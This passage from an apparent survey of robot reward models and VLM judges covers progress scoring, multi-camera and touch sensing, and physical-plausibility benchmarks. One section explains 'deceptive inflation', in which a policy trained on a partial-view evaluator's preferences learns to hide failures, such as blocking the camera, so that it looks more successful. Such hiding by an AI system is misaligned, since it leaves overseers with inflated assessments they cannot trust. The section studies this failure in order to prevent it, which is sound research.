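| Sequence | 24 | 9 | 0.366 |

All seven general VLMs caught fewer falls when given the whole video instead of two frames, but their warnings were more reliable. Models tend to miss brief events when they see the whole video, but with only two frames they may mistake a harmless movement away from the goal for a setback.

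Pair queries are probably the better choice for finding suspicious moments that a person will then check. Sequence queries suit automatic filtering, where nobody reviews each alarm. However, Liang and colleagues' Sequence queries also included frames from after the moment in question, which a live monitor would not have.

In a pair query, the model must answer +1 or −1 even if nothing has changed, so a policy trained on the answers would receive a reward or a penalty for standing still. The F1 score doesn't measure this weakness because the test leaves out seconds in which nothing changes.

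The wording of the prompt and the order of the frames also affect the results. Gemini 3.8 Flash had an F1 on falls of 0.240 with the GVL prompt, which shuffles the frames, 0.305 with a Sequence query and 0.329 with Pair queries. A result for "Gemini" or "GPT" therefore depends on both the model and how it was prompted.

### General models, trained judges and size

On this benchmark, the best general models beat every specialised judge at ranking whole rollouts, and they also had the best F1 on falls. That supports the case for general pretraining, but the general models may have trained on robot data too, and some judges received fewer frames. Robometer received eight frames per video, while the general models received one per second, up to 110. If a can fell and the robot recovered it between two of Robometer's frames, Robometer could not detect the fall.

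Trained judges responded to wrong placements more often than general models did. Robometer lowered its score after a wrong placement 19 percentage points more often than it usually did, while no general model exceeded its usual rate by more than 4 points. Training on mismatched videos and instructions may have helped, but even Robometer caught no more than half of these mistakes.

The results for VLAC-Cut give mixed support for training on failures. It learned from recordings with failures, setbacks and recoveries, and it had the best F1 on falls of any specialised single-camera judge. But it detected only 15% of lost achievements. In the first two suites, VLAC-Cut gave half of the failed attempts a final score as high as its median for completed attempts at the same task. Flora-Rewarder did this for 3% of failed attempts.

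Doubling the size of RynnValue, a trained judge that predicts the time left until completion, made little difference. Its F1 on falls was 0.235 with 4 billion parameters and 0.236 with 8 billion, while its rank agreement fell slightly, from 0.419 to 0.390. Among Anthropic's general models, F1 on falls with Sequence queries was 0.354 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.184 for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.122 for Haiku 5.5, though Haiku scored slightly higher than Sonnet with Pair queries. Using a better general model seems to help, but anyone training a small judge would probably gain more from changing its data than from doubling its size.

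RRM-Bench-1K doesn't test D&A, which describes a video before scoring it, or Rewarding DINO, which builds on frozen image features. So it cannot show whether blind description or better geometry would catch more falls.

### World models trained on repeated and reversed video

One proposed fix is to replace the VLM with a world model, which predicts how a scene will develop. *World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that VLMs are poorly prepared to judge change because they learn mostly from still images or widely spaced frames, so it builds its World Value Model (WVM) on a world model.

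Liang and colleagues report training WVM on short video clips whose frames are kept in order, repeated or reversed, with target scores that rise, stay level or fall to match. A model that scored clips only by elapsed time would fit the targets only for clips kept in order.

Repeated frames directly show a judge that time can pass without progress, which ReWiND's rewinding did not do. But the judge could learn from them to hold its score level only when the pixels stop changing, and a stuck robot usually keeps moving, perhaps closing its gripper on air.

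Wang and colleagues report that WVM has the best VOC on standard benchmarks, but that alone is weak evidence of how it scores setbacks. WVM also came out ahead on their more relevant test, Suboptimal-Value-Bench, for which people labeled individual frames in 800 imperfect rollouts. RRM-Bench-1K did not include WVM, so its response to drops and wrong placements is still unclear.

*LaST0.5* (2026) uses the same kind of training inside a robot policy. A small network scores the futures that the policy's world model predicts. If the first predicted score is below the estimate from the previous cycle, the system generates several alternative futures and acts on the one with the highest score. The robot can therefore respond to a falling score immediately, but it can also choose a future that the world model has predicted wrongly.

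### Learning from the moment of a retry

People who control robots by hand often miss a grasp, open the gripper and try again. Developers usually treat recordings of these attempts as noisy successes. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to teach a judge when its score should fall.

Their method, ReTVL, needs one mark per retry, at the moment when the correction begins. The score should fall in the run-up to this moment and rise again after it. During training, the method picks two moments near the mark, one of which should have the higher score V⁺ and the other the lower score V⁻. The loss is

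−w log σ((V⁺ − V⁻) / T)

T controls how sharply the loss responds to a difference in scores, and the weight w shrinks as the better moment gets further from the mark. If T is 0.1 and w is 1, a judge that gives 0.5 before the mistake and 0.6 when the correction begins has a loss of 1.31. Reversing the two scores lowers the loss to 0.31. Away from retries, the judge still learns from the share of the video that has passed, which sets the scale of the overall curve.

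Qin and colleagues trained the judge on 30 recordings for each of four tasks and tested it on another 20 per task. The second column of the table shows how often each judge scored the moments before a mistake above the moment of correction, and the third shows how often it scored the moments after a recovery above the moment of correction. The values for the clock follow from the definitions.

| Judge | Before the mistake | After the recovery | VOC |
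|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0 | 1 | 1.000 |
| Robometer | 0.086 | 0.828 | 0.994 |
| TOPReward | 0.329 | 0.917 | 0.903 |
| RECAP's value function | 0.296 | 0.854 | 0.985 |
| ReTVL | 0.740 | 0.967 | 0.987 |

Robometer's scores around these mistakes mostly followed how far the video had run, although it had the highest VOC of the four real judges. ReTVL had an advantage over Robometer, which had not trained on these four tasks. The comparison with RECAP's value function is fairer, because Qin and colleagues trained their version from the same base model as ReTVL. In that comparison, the retry marks account for most of the rise from 0.296 to 0.740.

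Comparisons also worked better than the simpler approach of writing dips into the target curve. The simpler approach scored 0.486 for moments before a mistake, while its VOC rose to 0.994.

The better scores also improved robot policies. Qin and colleagues cut 200 mixed-quality recordings per task (80 for the simplest) into short stretches and weighted each from 0 to 1 by how much the judge's score rose. A stretch with an average rise got 0.5. On test recordings, ReTVL gave the stretches that annotators marked as bad an average weight of 0.11, while RECAP's value function gave them 0.54. Over 80 trials, the policies succeeded 41% of the time with equal weights, 63% with RECAP's weights and 80% with ReTVL's.

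This approach depends on somebody noticing the mistake. If an operator puts the product in the wrong basket and carries on, there is no retry to mark. Qin and colleagues also concede that some corrections fail, so the score should not always recover afterwards. They haven't yet used ReTVL as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the policy could make mistakes unlike those in the recordings.

### Counting steps instead of seconds

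Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ProcVLM*, go after the time labels themselves. Their pipeline uses a large VLM to divide about 400,000 recordings into subtasks. It then gives each subtask a share of the total progress and spreads that share over the subtask according to how much the image changes:

p(t) = Σ(up to t) w·r / Σ(whole video) w·r

For each moment, r is its share of the visual change within the subtask. The weight w is the subtask's length divided by the average subtask length, limited to between 0.75 and 1.25. Suppose a robot takes 80 seconds to grasp a cup and 20 to put it down. The average is 50 seconds, so the raw weights are 1.6 and 0.4, which the limits change to 1.25 and 0.75. The grasp therefore counts for 62.5% of the progress instead of 80%.

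This removes much of the reward for being slow, but the label still cannot fall, because w and r are never negative. If a can drops during a subtask, the image changes a lot, so the label rises faster.

ProcVLM lists the remaining actions before scoring, which gives it another way to register a setback: dropping a can should put "pick up the can" back on the list. Feng and colleagues tested it on groups of shuffled frames from unseen simulated tasks, so it couldn't infer progress from a frame's position. ProcVLM had a VOC of 0.728, compared with 0.530 for Robometer and 0.716 for Robo-Dopamine, though Robo-Dopamine was given an input format it wasn't designed for.

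The results on RRM-Bench-1K are worse. ProcVLM's F1 for detecting drops in task progress was only 0.201. It caught 46.5% of the drops but lowered its score in about a third of the seconds in which the task advanced. Filtering rollouts by its final scores worked no better than chance. ProcVLM was not adapted to the benchmark's tasks, which may explain part of the gap. On RoboFAC, a separate set of robot failures, one successful example per task cut ProcVLM's error on failed videos from 0.200 to 0.124, and adding one example of each type of failure lowered it only to 0.119.

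ProcVLM's scores can still help with imperfect demonstrations. After 10,000 training steps on 50 recordings of bowl stacking, a real robot's success rate, counting partial successes, was 83.3% with ProcVLM and 70.8% with ordinary imitation. Feng and colleagues think the scores reduced the influence of repeated grasp attempts, which is easier than detecting every fall.

### What would settle the question

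A judge can't ignore time altogether, because progress can depend on what came before. If a recipe calls for three stirs, the image after the second may look the same as the image after the third. *RoboValue* (2026) tests this with repeated actions that leave the scene looking alike. It also includes rollouts that share the same initial failure, after which the robot either fixes the mistake or carries on without correcting it. A score based only on elapsed time would follow the same curve in both cases if the rollouts were equally long. A good judge should lower its score at the failure in both cases and restore it only once the robot has fixed the mistake.

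The most informative experiment would combine such pairs with the causes labelled in RRM-Bench-1K, and would build three judges from the same VLM. One would only be prompted, another would be trained on reversed and relabelled successes, and the third on real failures. All three would receive the same frames, up to the moment being judged. For each type of failure, researchers would compare how often the score fell after the event with how often it fell while the task was advancing.

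If the prompted version caught both wrong placements and drops, with few false alarms, there would be a much weaker case for collecting failures. If only the version trained on real failures could do this on robots and tasks outside its training data, that would show that neither general pretraining nor synthetic failures were enough.

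## What cameras leave out: hidden views, contact and force

A judge can only detect a failure that leaves some trace in its input. If the robot's arm blocks the camera while a cup tips over, or the gripper holds a mug too loosely, the images may look the same as in a successful attempt. A stronger model or more training data can improve the judge's guess, but establishing what happened in a particular attempt requires another camera or sometimes another kind of sensor.

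### Rewards learned from a partial view

Lang and colleagues worked out what reward learning does in this situation. In their setting, an evaluator compares recordings, as in the 2017 method, but the recordings leave out part of the state. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and tends to prefer the recording with the higher expected return under that belief. Standard reward learning treats these preferences as if the evaluator had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it learns the following return, up to a constant:

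G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

Here s is the true course of events, and O(s) is what the camera recorded. The sum runs over every possible course of events s′. B is the probability the evaluator assigns to s′, and G(s′) is the true return of s′. A policy trained on G_obs maximises how good its behaviour looks.

Suppose a robot has to stand a cup on a shelf in front of one camera. A standing cup is worth 10 and a fallen one 0. If the robot keeps its arm out of the camera's view, it succeeds 60% of the time. If it reaches across the view, it succeeds only 40% of the time, but its arm hides the cup and the evaluator assigns an 80% chance that the cup is standing.

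| Method | True average return | Average return the evaluator infers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm out of view | 6 | 6 |
| Arm across the view | 4 | 8 |

Training on the evaluator's preferences favours the worse method. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where a policy looks better than an optimal one and the evaluator overestimates it by more than it overestimates the optimal one. Here, the evaluator overestimates each failure hidden behind the arm by 8, which averages 4.8 over all attempts. The robot need not intend to deceive. The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object in 2017 is probably an example.

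A sceptical evaluator causes the opposite fault, overjustification, in which the policy gives up some true return to keep the evaluator from underrating it. Suppose the cup belongs at the back of the shelf, out of sight, and the robot always gets it there, for a return of 10. The evaluator puts the success rate at one half, so it estimates a return of 5. If the robot first pushes a box aside to clear the view, the delay lowers the true return to 7, but the evaluator can now see the cup and also estimates 7. Training therefore favours pushing the box.

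Lang and colleagues prove that one of these faults must occur if the best-looking policy is not truly optimal and the optimal policy is not among the best-looking ones. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. It concerns fully optimised policies, so it doesn't predict how often real training goes wrong.

A better judge can reduce the problem. If it had learned that robots reaching across the camera's view succeed only 40% of the time, it would infer 4 successes for that method, and training would favour the method that keeps the view clear. But it still couldn't identify which attempts had succeeded, and its 40% estimate would become out of date as the policy changed.

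### When more comparisons do not help

Lang and colleagues tried to fix this by giving the learning algorithm information about what the evaluator can see and believes. They tested the corrected method on four small simulated software-installation problems. It found the best policy in three of them, while standard reward learning found it in none.

The correction has a limit, however. Even with unlimited comparisons and an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs, the data fit every return function of the form

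G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ is any change in the returns that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the camera shows. (G′ must also be a return that some reward function could produce.) Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity.

Suppose a firm and a loose grip on a mug always look the same on camera, and the evaluator assumes a 70% chance that the grip is firm. If a firm grip is worth x and a loose one y, the evaluator's comparisons can determine only the weighted average 0.7x + 0.3y. This average is 7 if the true values are 10 and 0, but it is also 7 if the values are 1 and 21. A reward function that scores the loose grip far higher therefore fits the data equally well, and more videos of the same kind cannot rule it out.

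Shaking the mug gives the learning algorithm information that no number of still grips would. If the mug wobbles, the evaluator might lower its estimate of the chance of a firm grip to 20%. Ignoring any effect of the shaking itself on return, the two videos differ in apparent return by 0.5(x − y). That difference is 5, so x − y must be 10.

### What a worse view costs

Liang and colleagues labelled each camera view in RRM-Bench-1K by whether it showed enough to judge the task. More than a third of the views showed only part of the evidence or too little of it. They then tested judges on the same moments from a sufficient view and a reduced one, so that only the camera changed. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for rises and falls in the task state. The general models received the whole video.

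| Evaluator | Sufficient view | Reduced view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.618 | 0.557 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.588 | 0.561 |
| Robometer | 0.582 | 0.527 |
| RynnValue, 8 billion parameters | 0.570 | 0.441 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.559 | 0.491 |
| SOLE-R1 | 0.494 | 0.498 |

The reduced view lowered the scores of 24 of the 26 evaluators in this test. The median loss was modest, at about 0.045, but most reduced views still showed some of the evidence, and the evaluators already made many mistakes with a good view.

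A few camera views showed nothing of the task, but most evaluators that compared two frames still reported progress. VLMs that received the whole video kept their scores almost constant. This is more sensible, but the benchmark counts it as an error because the task state was changing out of sight. None of the tested interfaces lets a judge report that evidence is missing, which is partly a limit of the test. A model that must answer +1 or −1 cannot report the problem even if it recognises it.

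Additional cameras helped the judges that take each view as a separate input. All four versions of Robo-Dopamine improved, and SOLE-R1 rose from 0.506 to 0.548. With three synchronised cameras, all five judges did better with a reduced main view plus the other two views than with a sufficient main view alone. Flora-Rewarder, which received its views tiled into one image, got slightly worse, falling from 0.541 to 0.524. Evidently, the way a judge combines views matters as well as the number of views.

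### Combining cameras in AnyviewMeter

Tu and colleagues show the same with AnyviewMeter, their adaptation of Robometer. In a simulated stacking task, a version trained on ordinary images had an average progress error of 0.135 with one camera placed outside the range of training angles. Averaging its scores from that camera and a second, fixed camera raised the error to 0.143. AnyviewMeter processed the images from both cameras together and reduced the error to 0.045.

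It makes two changes to Robometer. The first gives the model the line of sight for every image patch. If c is the camera's position and d is the direction of the line, the model receives d and the moment m = c × d, which together fix the line in space. For two patches from different cameras, the quantity

d₁ · m₂ + m₁ · d₂

is zero only if their lines meet or are parallel. Suppose one camera is 1 m above the table and looks horizontally, and a second looks across its line at a right angle. If the second is also 1 m up, the lines meet and the result is 0. If it is 10 cm higher, the result is 0.1 in size, and the two patches cannot show the same point.

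The second change is that AnyviewMeter lets frames from the same instant use information from each other, while still hiding later frames from them. Robometer processes its input in order, so when frames from two cameras alternate, the second camera's frame can use information from the first's but not the reverse.

Across four simulated tasks, AnyviewMeter's error was 41% to 69% lower than that of averaged single-camera scores. Most of the reduction came from how it compares frames rather than from the geometry of the lines of sight. In a cube-picking task, a model that already received both cameras had an error of 0.049. The new way of comparing frames, together with longer training, cut this to 0.037, and adding the lines of sight cut it to 0.034. With only one camera, the lines of sight reduced the error more, by 14% to 27%.

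On a real arm with one fixed and one wrist camera, the average error fell from 0.103 to 0.081. The test recordings were all demonstrations with progress labels based on time, some of them played backwards or frozen, so the result is weak evidence about natural failures. Tu and colleagues have not yet trained a policy on the scores. They note that geometry helps to interpret a view but cannot recover what something blocks, which only the second camera can do.

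### Judges that can decline to answer

If no camera shows the outcome, the most useful output from a judge is that the outcome can't be determined. In *ProgressLM*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained a small VLM that can output "N/A" instead of a progress percentage. The model receives a demonstration of the task and one image, finds the demonstration step closest to the image and estimates progress from there. To create unanswerable cases, the researchers altered either the demonstration or the image so that they no longer matched.

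Most of the existing VLMs tested gave a score even when a mismatch made the case unanswerable, while ProgressLM consistently recognised the mismatches. ProgressLM wrongly refused 0.1% of answerable images when the camera angle matched the demonstration, but 11.7% when the angle differed. One open model with 38 billion parameters was also fairly good at detecting unanswerable cases, but it refused 51.3% of answerable images from a different angle. A high detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate of false refusals.

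Liang and colleagues point out that "N/A" here means a mismatch with the demonstration, not a missing view. An image of the right cup on the right shelf may match the demonstration quite well even with an arm in front of it. ProgressLM shows that training can teach a judge to refuse, but its test doesn't cover refusing because the view is blocked.

Developers also have to decide what reward to give when the judge refuses to score an attempt. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) uses a review criterion that distinguishes a lack of useful progress from a lack of visual evidence, but allows zero reward for either. In the shelf example, a zero would remove the incentive to block the camera, since the clear view earns 6. But it would also give zero to the cup that the robot correctly placed at the back, giving the robot even more reason to waste time on the box. Leaving such attempts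 out of training, or having a person check some of them, avoids punishing hidden successes. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing partial observations, which are easy to collect, with a smaller number of full ones, which are harder to collect.

### Contact and force in images

Adding cameras helps only if the missing information is visible from some angle, and differences in grip force can be too small to see. For example, if a robot holds a rigid 300 g mug between two fingers with a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger must press with at least 0.3 × 9.8 / (2 × 0.5) = 2.9 N. The mug therefore slips at 2.5 N and holds at 4 N. If the rubber on the fingers compresses by 1 mm for every 10 N, the two grips differ by 0.15 mm, which is less than a tenth of a pixel in the image from a camera 1 m away with a focal length of 600 pixels.

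*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) measured how well VLM judges assess robot tasks that depend on contact. Thirteen judges classified 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources as successes or failures. Their scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, for which guessing gives 0.50. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. No judge scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks with tight contact, such as inserting a peg.

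Training on failures did not help with assembly. The five judges built to detect failures scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on these tasks, for which nobody had adapted them. A majority vote of the three best judges reached only 0.55. Wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning.

These results are partly due to the model missing evidence that was in the images. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini find the part of the image that would decide the outcome, cropped the video to that part and asked again. Average accuracy rose by 2.3 points, and accuracy on assembly rose from 0.567 to 0.591. Newer models may find more of this evidence.

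*Can Visual World Models See Force?* (2026) probes the features of video models for information about contact force. The probes could detect contact, but their force estimates covered a narrower range than the real forces, so the features were much less useful for telling a light push from a hard one. Training on robot data made no measurable difference in three of four pairs of models. In the fourth, it raised the score for tracking force from 0.35 to 0.46 with a gripper camera, but not on a second dataset (0.18 before and 0.15 after). More robot video alone therefore looks like an unreliable way to teach a judge about force.

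### Rewards learned from touch

A touch sensor on the fingers measures some of what the camera misses. In *TaRL*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on touch alone. The sensor on each finger maps how the finger's soft surface deforms in three directions. The network and training follow ReWiND, with these maps in place of video. Failed attempts have a target score of 0 throughout.

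The benefit was clearest after the robot made contact. In a successful gear assembly, ReWiND's visual score rose quickly, then levelled off once the gripper reached the target, while the touch score kept rising until the gears were in place. The touch model also worked when the researchers moved the object, but moving it shrank the gap between the visual model's scores for successes and failures from 0.5 to 0.1, even though that model had trained on several object positions.

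| Task | Success without touch reward | Success with touch reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nut threading, simulated | 34% | 56% |
| Cube pickup, real | 37% | 97% |

In the real-robot tests, success at picking up a peg rose by 45 percentage points, but success at inserting it rose by only 10. The baseline used only a human's verdict on each attempt, with no visual progress score, so some of the gain may come from having any dense reward rather than from touch. The simulated tests are better evidence that touch itself helps, because they added the touch score to a visual reward. This sped up training, and the learned touch score worked better than a handwritten reward for detecting a grasp.

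TaRL can learn the pattern of a good grasp, but it cannot tell a safe grip from the same pattern at twice the force. Before training, Wu and colleagues divide every map in a recording by the recording's largest value, which helps the model generalise across objects. Grip readings of 1, 2, 4 and 2, 4, 8 therefore both become 0.25, 0.5, 1. TaRL also needs new demonstrations and a new model for every task, so it is far from a general judge.

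### Force and joint measurements

Other 2026 systems use the size of the force. *Learning to Leverage Compliance* (2026) adds penalties for measured contact loads to a reward for finishing the task. On four real connector-assembly tasks, its policies succeeded 94% of the time, and their average peak force was about 30% lower and average peak torque 64% lower than with the comparison method. In *From Reach to Insert*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give touch readings to a critic, the network that estimates expected return during training. With a clearance of 0.05 mm, their method succeeded 67% of the time and reduced the maximum force by 60%. *CoTacWAM* (2026) uses touch and joint measurements in a separate detector that confirms a failure before the robot corrects it. All three are designed for contact-heavy manipulation, and none is a general judge that accepts any written instruction.

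Many robots could supply force information without touch sensors. A push on the gripper changes the torque at the joints, so software can estimate the push by subtracting the torque required for free movement from the measured torque. If the measured torque at a joint is 7 N·m and free movement requires 5 N·m, the remaining 2 N·m corresponds to a force of 4 N at the end of a 0.5 m arm. The survey *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026) notes that this method requires an accurate model of the arm's movement and that many standard arms lack torque sensors. *FACTR 2* (2026) instead learns the free-movement torque for inexpensive arms. Policies that used this estimate did better at insertion and at screwing on caps than policies that used the raw motor current.

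Even joint positions can be informative. In *Blind Precise Assembly* (2026), a policy inserts real pegs using only its joint encoders and its previous actions. A judge that receives only video may therefore lack evidence that the robot already records.

General models may be able to use such readings without special training. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot in five contact tasks, with 20 trials each. It succeeded in 14% of trials with camera images alone, 30% with touch images added and 50% when the touch information came as a written description of the forces. These trials tested control rather than judging, but a judge's prompt could include the same descriptions.

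### Which evidence needs which sensor

| Question for the judge | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the cup standing behind the arm? | A second camera, or moving the arm away |
| Is the cube on top of the other one or behind it? | A camera from the side |
| Is the plug fully in its socket? | A close-up if the gap is visible, otherwise force or a gentle pull |
| Is the grip on a rigid mug firm enough? | Touch or force, or a test lift |
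| How tight is the screw? | Torque |

Better vision helps least with the last two rows. A video of the whole task can give indirect evidence, such as the mug slipping later, but by then it is too late to prevent the fall. Video can also show how many times a screw has turned, but a screw with a dirty thread may stop early and look tight.

Researchers could use FailBench to test how much of the difficulty comes from information missing from the images. Four of its sources, including some of the hardest, also recorded force and torque or sound, but the tests used only video. Researchers could give one current model the full video, a close-up, the close-up with force readings, and the force readings alone, and have people judge the same close-ups. If people did well from the close-ups, the evidence would be in the images and better models could learn to use it. If accuracy rose only with the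 force readings, visual pretraining and more video of failures would not be enough.

Hidden views need a separate test that lets judges answer "cannot tell" when they score the paired views in RRM-Bench-1K. A good judge would give that answer often for insufficient views and rarely for views that show the same moment clearly.

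## Can the judges tell what is physically possible or safe?

Even with a clear view and force readings, a judge can mix up three questions: whether the robot completed the task, whether the motion obeys physics, and whether the motion was safe. A single total doesn't show which of these went wrong. The judge in *RoboAlign-R1* (2026), for example, gives up to 5 points for following the instruction and finishing the task, up to 3 for realistic contact and physics, and up to 1 each for smooth video and for outcomes that fit the robot's actions. The table applies this rubric to three invented clips.

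| Clip | Task done | Obeys physics | Safe | Points out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot shelves a cup, which passes through the edge of the shelf on the way | Yes | No | Unclear | 7 |
| The robot puts the cup down beside the shelf | No | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| The robot shelves the cup, and its elbow just misses a person's face | Yes | Yes | No | 10 |

The second clip loses one of the three instruction-following points and both success points, so it ties with a clip of an impossible event. The near miss gets full marks because the rubric has no item for safety.

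### Testing policies in generated video

Everything in a recording of a real robot is physically possible, so judges have little need to check the physics. The check matters now because developers test and train policies in video predicted by world models, which can show impossible events such as a cup passing through a shelf.

Wan and colleagues call this requirement outcome preservation, meaning that a generated rollout should end in the same success or failure as the real one would have. Otherwise a policy can succeed in the video where the robot would have failed. One system they describe, VeoEval, runs policies inside a simulator built on Google's Veo video model but still has a person score each rollout. Another, GigaWorld-1, has people rate task success and video fidelity together on a single four-level scale, then trains a VLM to reproduce the ratings. This makes large tests practical,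 but the single rating again combines two of the three questions, whether the task succeeded and whether the video is faithful.

Impossible events are common in these videos. For *RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked 761 robot videos from five generators. Depending on the generator, 10% to 53% of the videos showed an object passing through something solid or becoming embedded in it. More than half of each generator's videos showed rigid parts of the robot bending or stretching.

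### ReWorld, RoboGaze and RoboJudge

Training a separate output for each question is one way to keep the questions apart. In *ReWorld*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added four outputs to a pretrained video model, for physics, plausible robot motion, task completion and visual quality. The physics output uses features from an early layer, which keep fine detail, and the task output uses features from a late one. GPT-4o rated robot videos from 1 to 6 on all four points. A program then selected about 235,000 pairs of videos that differed a lot on one point and little on the other three. Each output learned mainly from the pairs that differed on its point, through the Bradley–Terry loss. A second loss on the combined score kept the four outputs on a similar scale.

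Five experts annotated 300 videos to test the model. The model's judgments matched their preferences 87.2% of the time on robot motion, 84.6% on visual quality, 81.3% on task completion and 79.1% on physics. The physics figure is hard to interpret because all 300 videos came from RH20T, a collection of real robot recordings. Real recordings can't show impossible events, such as a cup passing through a shelf, so the experts must have been rating something subtler. The test therefore doesn't show whether the model can detect the impossible events that video generators produce.

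*RoboGaze* (2026) replaces the score with a written report of what failed, when and how badly. It calls a general VLM repeatedly and needs no training. It first divides the instruction into subtasks and the video into four-second windows. For each subtask, it selects at most three of six kinds of failure and makes a separate call to check for each. A final "critic" call checks the findings against the video and accepts, rejects or merges them.

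Its benchmark has 914 generated clips, 210 of which have no failures. The table compares reports with those of human annotators, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the VLM. The human row covers a subset of 180 clips.

| Method | Match with annotated failures (F1) | Failure-free clips left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step prompt | 30.2 | 19% |
| RoboGaze | 66.4 | 91% |
| One human against another | 74.6 | 93% |

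The critic accounts for most of the improvement on failure-free clips. In a test with a smaller VLM, the system left 86% of these clips unflagged with the critic and only 21% without it. But the critic sometimes discards a serious failure, so the system found 91% of severe failures with it and 94% without it. This tradeoff is good for filtering training videos but worse for a safety alarm.

The remaining gap to human agreement is mainly in physical plausibility and visual quality, where the annotators also disagreed most. RoboGaze does not assess safety or feasibility, so a robot may be unable to carry out a motion even when the report is empty, which means only that no failure is visible.

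*RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well judges agree with people on physics and on the task separately. People rated 800 videos, made by ten generators, on both using a scale of 1 to 5. They rated physics without regard to the instruction, so a robot that does the wrong thing in a physically realistic way can still get a 5 for physics. The table gives the correlation with the human ratings for some of the judges tested.

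| Judge | Physics | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.611 | 0.709 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.505 | 0.655 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.489 | 0.733 |
| PhyJudge-9B, trained to judge physics in video | 0.417 | 0.585 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.379 | 0.461 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-32B, specialised for robots | 0.261 | 0.484 |
| RoboJudge-9B | 0.645 | 0.775 |

Most judges were worse at grading physics than at grading the task, and none of the seven robot-specialised VLMs exceeded a correlation of 0.261 on physics. Even a judge whose grades correlate fairly well with a human's can often give a different grade. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the same physics grade as the human in only 24.5% of cases, compared with 20% expected from random guessing.

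RoboJudge-9B is Qwen3.5-9B after further training on about 12,000 videos. Three VLMs proposed grades for the videos, and people corrected the grades. The training clearly taught the model something about physics, but its lead over Gemini on physics is small. Ma and colleagues claim statistical support for the gains on the task and overall, but do not claim it for physics. The training and test videos also came from the same generators, so the judge may have learned those generators' typical faults.

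### Realistic videos of the wrong action

Ratings for physics and for the task often differ. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, a gripper moves believably but never finishes packing, and people gave it 4 for physics and 2 for the task. In another, a hand completes an insertion although objects change along the way, and people gave it 3 for physics and 5 for the task. When RoboJudge-9B ranked 17 generators, LingBot Video MoE Base, LongCat and SVD-XT did relatively well on physics and much worse on the task. A developer who chose a generator by physics alone could get believable videos in which the robots don't do the task.

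Visual quality is an even weaker guide to physical plausibility. In a study by Peng and colleagues, GPT-4o gave five generators between 7.0 and 7.3 out of 10 for visual quality, while their physics grades ranged from 3.1 to 5.9.

### Finding the moment when something impossible happens

RoboProbe (November 2026) contains the newest test of VLMs on physical violations. It adds 130 real demonstrations to the generated videos and uses five questions, each about one kind of violation. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen video with the violation ranks above a randomly chosen video without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The two VLMs in the table received 16 evenly spaced frames per video.

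| Violation | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | RoboProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object moves before anything touches it | 0.744 | 0.800 | 0.889 |
| An object appears, vanishes or doubles | 0.911 | 0.919 | 0.957 |
| An object passes through a solid | 0.683 | 0.781 | 0.894 |
| A rigid part of the robot bends | 0.770 | 0.795 | 0.851 |
| A rigid object changes shape | 0.735 | 0.843 | 0.881 |

Current VLMs recognise many physical violations, most reliably when an object vanishes or doubles. They do worst when one object passes through another, an event that may last only a few frames.

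RoboProbe measures the scene before it decides. To find bending, it tracks points on each part of the robot in 3D and looks for the single rotation R and shift T that best explain how the whole part moved. The error for a point is

r = ‖R·x + T − x(t)‖ / L

where x is the point's original position, x(t) its position at time t and L the length of the part. If a point on a 40 cm forearm ends up 2 cm from where a rigid forearm would have carried it, r is 0.05. In each frame, the system takes the 90th percentile of these errors, so that a few badly tracked points don't decide the result, and then scores the video by its worst frame.

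For solids, geometry only selects suspicious frames, such as those where substantial parts of an object lie on both sides of a surface, and Gemini then judges them. With the same Gemini model and basic prompt, selecting frames this way raised the score from 0.781 to 0.894. Adding frames alone may not achieve this, since GPT-5.5's overall agreement with people in RoboJudge's test stayed at 0.62 whether it received two, four or eight frames per second. Gemini could evidently recognise many of these violations once it had the right frames, so its failures were partly due to not focusing on those frames rather than to a lack of physical knowledge.

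The geometric checks also raise false alarms. Each flagged 8% to 18% of the real demonstrations, 12% on average, compared with 8% for Gemini. The check for solids flagged about 71 of 239 videos from the generator Cosmos3 Nano, but annotators had found only about 25 violations, so at least 46 flags were wrong. RoboProbe's lead over Gemini was also smaller on another group's benchmark, at 0.787 to 0.736 for solids and 0.788 to 0.780 for changes in an object's appearance. Measured evidence helps, but the measurements come from networks that can misestimate shape and depth.

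### What the ASIMOV benchmarks test

A motion can obey every physical law and still injure someone. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models recognise such dangers. The second version, which *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced, has three parts:

- Given a scenario based on real injury reports, the model names the likely injury or its severity.
- Given an image and the limits of a particular robot, such as how much it can lift, the model identifies which objects it must leave alone.
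- Given a video of a developing danger, the model has to recognise the risk and when to intervene.

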